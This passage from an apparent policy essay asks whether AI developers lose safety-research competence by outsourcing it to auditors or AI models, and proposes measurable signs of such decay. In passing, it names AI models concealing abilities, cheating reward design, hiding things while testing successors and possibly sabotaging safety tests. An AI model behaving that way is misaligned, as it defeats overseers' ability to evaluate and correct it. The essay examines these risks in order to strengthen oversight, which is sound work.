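It is less clear that a developer could rebuild a lost safety team this way. The people who build a model can tell from a single number how far behind they are, but a company has no comparable score for whether its staff would recognise a model that was concealing its abilities. Someone has to judge that from experience, and a company that has lost its experienced people may not know whom to hire.

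Job mobility would help, because safety researchers often change employers and take their skills with them. Jan Leike left OpenAI and was leading similar work at Anthropic within the same month. Published research helps too, but it rarely explains how a team got a difficult experiment to work, and developers withhold some details of biological and chemical risks for good reason. A year spent recruiting would inconvenience a gear maker, but an AI developer may train and release several models in that time.

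### Apple buys from Google

Apple, by contrast, announced with Google in January 2026 that the next Apple Foundation Models, which run the voice assistant Siri and other features, would be based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology (Google, 2026). Bloomberg's *Apple, Google Confirm Multiyear Deal for AI Technology, Siri* (2026) put the expected price at about $1 billion a year.

Apple seems to have been an informed buyer. TechBriefly (2026) reports that Apple tested technology from OpenAI and Anthropic before choosing Google, and that its agreement with Google is not exclusive. A company with no experts might have chosen by reputation, and would have found it hard to switch later.

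Apple also kept much of the integration. It described the five models that came out in June as "custom-built in collaboration with Google". MacStories' *The Third Generation of Apple’s Foundation Models and AFM Core Advanced* explains that Apple trained the cloud models on its own data, then refined them with data from Google's most advanced models. *Apple quiere dejarlo claro* (Luis A., 2026) reports that an Apple program called the System Orchestrator determines what each request needs, such as a user's messages, an action in an app or whatever is on the screen. Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, stressed this independence when he told reporters that the new system contained "none" of Google Assistant (MacRumors, *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant*, 2026).

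In Fine and Whitney's terms, it is hard to tell whether Apple depends on Google for capacity or for knowledge. This was Apple's third generation of models, so it has people who know how to train them. But it concluded that Google's technology was the most capable foundation available, which suggests it could not have made anything as good in time. If Google withdrew, Apple would presumably keep the models it has. It would have more difficulty with the next generation, for which it would need to find another source of advanced data or do without.

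Apple has also cut some Siri jobs, but Levytam (2026), in *Apple Reportedly Cuts Siri Jobs Tied to Older Infrastructure*, reports that the cuts affected people working on the old system, not those behind the rebuilt assistant. If so, Apple is not dismissing the staff who understand what it bought. It may still miss some of the people it cut, because those who spent years on the old system often know why it had to work as it did.

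Apple's experience suggests that a company can buy very advanced AI research without becoming helpless, at least in the first year. The precedent is less reassuring for safety research, because developers cannot choose among suppliers as freely. Apple could try finished models from three companies, but a developer that wants someone to examine an unreleased model's training has only a few organisations to choose from, and each needs weeks to learn how the developer works.

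### Outside researchers as a shared resource

Those organisations resemble the toolmakers and technicians in an industrial commons, because several developers rely on them and none has to maintain them. Developers add to this shared expertise when they fund outsiders, publish methods or lose staff. Miles Brundage, for example, led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team until he left in 2024. He is now at AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes auditing, and is the first author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, so the industry can still draw on what he knows.

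Hiring moves researchers the other way, from outside organizations to AI developers. Microsoft's superintelligence team has hired several researchers from the nonprofit institute Ai2. The team's leader, Ali Farhadi, told Foley (2026) in *Microsoft 2.5* that self-sufficiency was a long-term mission. Evaluators' staff are probably attractive recruits too, because they have seen how several developers work.

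Suppose five developers all use one evaluator, and one of them hires its best researcher. She is worth £2 million a year to her new employer, but her absence makes the evaluator's tests worse, which costs the five developers £800,000 a year each, or £4 million in total. The company that hired her is £1.2 million better off, and the five together are £2 million worse off. These figures are invented, and the true loss may be smaller, because a researcher who changes employer usually goes on doing research and may publish it, whereas a toolmaker who retires when his factory closes contributes nothing more. But she is certainly no longer independent of the developers.

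Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors, in either direction, to protect auditors' independence. This is a reasonable safeguard against favours, but it would also slow down a developer that could recover lost skill by hiring auditors. They consider it urgent to increase the number of auditors without lowering their quality, so they evidently think there are too few for the work they want done. If the number grows quickly, losing a few auditors to developers will hardly matter.

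### Handing research to AI models

Developers can now also stop practising research by giving it to their own models. NPR mentions a November 2026 METR report on Anthropic's use of AI to significantly speed up its model development. Because this kind of work stays inside the company, no contractor can raise the price or use what it learned to serve a rival, and staff can usually inspect a fuller record of the work than a contractor would give them. The company could still lose competence, because people lose skill when they stop doing the work, whether a contractor or a model takes it over.

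Williams and Scurrell hypothesize that a person who has already mastered a skill can hand over the task and become more efficient, but a person who is still learning may never acquire the skill. They base this on research in which adults relied on tools to remember and work things out for them. They say nobody has systematically documented such a loss among people early in their careers.

If AI developers do face this decay, a research team could look healthy for years. Take a team of 20 in which 15 people learned to design experiments before they had capable AI models to do it. If a fifth of those 15 leave each year, about five remain after five years, and newcomers who have mostly read the models' summaries outnumber them by three to one. The team's output might have risen throughout. The team would discover the gap in its skills only when a model made a mistake that the newcomers could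 not see, and it might not discover the gap even then.

Safety research has an extra difficulty, because the AI assistant may be closely related to the model under study. A contractor who misses a flaw in a motor does not share the flaw, but an AI model that helps test its successor could have the same blind spots, or could be hiding something itself. This problem could also affect outside evaluators. Williams and Scurrell recommend simulated users that test products continuously, and Brundage and colleagues suggest letting AI models summarise material too sensitive for auditors to read. If developers and auditors rely on the same few models, the auditors' checks are less independent than they look.

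AI models could also reduce the harm. A researcher who has lost touch with a field can ask a model to explain the literature, repeat an old experiment or look for errors in a contractor's report. This might make relearning much faster than it was for Fiat's engineers. If the models' judgement becomes reliably better than people's, it will matter less that people are out of practice, but the company will still need a way to establish that the models are reliable.

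### Why the comparison with outsourcing may fail

A sceptic could fairly say that AI developers do not buy safety research the way Fiat bought dashboards. Developers train the models, hold the data and employ many of the field's leading researchers, while evaluators must ask them for access. So far, most of the detailed knowledge has passed from the companies to the outsiders. Google DeepMind's safety team nearly doubled in under two years, and a few dozen visiting assessors could not replace a team like that even if a company wanted them to.

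The skills used in safety research also overlap with those used in ordinary model development. Engineers who design rewards to train models to write better software learn how models cheat, because a model that cheats is useless to customers. People who build monitoring tools, run experiments and study why training went wrong get the same practice whether or not the work is called safety. A developer that closed every safety team would therefore keep much of this competence, unlike a carmaker that loses its knowledge of seats after outsourcing them because it has no other reason to study them. Microsoft's progress suggests that the developer could hire people with much of the missing expertise.

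On this view, a developer that releases a dangerous model probably employs people who know it is dangerous. When Leike left OpenAI, he complained about resources and priorities, not about his colleagues' competence. More staff training would not help a company whose managers overrule its experts.

This is a strong argument about AI developers as they are in 2026, and it makes a loss on the scale of Fiat's unlikely for now. It is weaker for skills that no product needs. Engineers get constant practice at preventing bad code because customers notice it. But the product would seem no worse if a company lost the ability to study, for example, whether a model that didn't sabotage a safety test could have done so. Researchers who do this work depend on the company to keep paying for it without a visible return. The comparison therefore depends mainly on how far the two sets of skills overlap. Outsiders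 could learn more about that by watching how developers handle findings about problems customers notice and problems they don't.

### Signs of decay

The total time a company takes to fix a problem can mislead, because it doesn't show which stage caused the delay. Suppose an evaluator reports a faulty monitor on 1 March. Staff reproduce the fault in five days and find the cause by 15 March, managers approve the repair on 1 June, and it is in place on 8 June. The company took 99 days, but its experts spent 78 of them waiting for a decision, which suggests a problem with priorities. If staff had needed until the middle of May to reproduce the fault, lost skill would be a likelier explanation. Railtrack understood the defect at Hatfield but did not get the new rail fitted, so it would have done well at the early stages and badly at the last one.

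A developer can also check how many of the problems outsiders find were already known to its own staff. If outsiders find 15 serious problems in a model and the in-house team had already found ten of them, the team caught two-thirds. A fall to five out of 15 two models later would suggest that the team has become less capable, but only if the outsiders are about as skilled as before and look in similar places. Outsiders who deliberately search where the company hasn't looked will make a good team appear worse.

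Williams and Scurrell suggest measures that would suit staff who work with AI models. A company could track how well people do a task unaided, and how often they challenge a wrong answer. Each year, for instance, it might give researchers ten reports of experiments, three with planted errors, and count how many of the three they catch.

| What to watch | What would suggest decay | A harmless explanation |
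|---|---|---|
| Reproducing outside results | Staff need more time, or more help from the evaluator | The evaluator used data it could not share |
| Specifying outside tests | Requests become vague, or copy what another developer asked for | The company wants assessors to set their own priorities |
| Answering recommendations | The company accepts or rejects them without technical reasons | Lawyers advised it to say little |
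| Finding problems first | In-house staff had already found a shrinking share of what outsiders report | Outsiders have better tools or are looking in new places |
| Working without AI | People catch fewer planted errors in experiments | The test no longer resembles their work |
| Succession | Only one person can explain how a safeguard works | The safeguard is new |

Embedded assessors could collect some of this, since they ask a developer's staff for explanations and repeated tests every week. It would be easiest to start by recording the dates when the assessor reported each finding, when the staff reproduced it and when they could explain it. The assessor could publish the intervals between these dates without revealing anything about the model.
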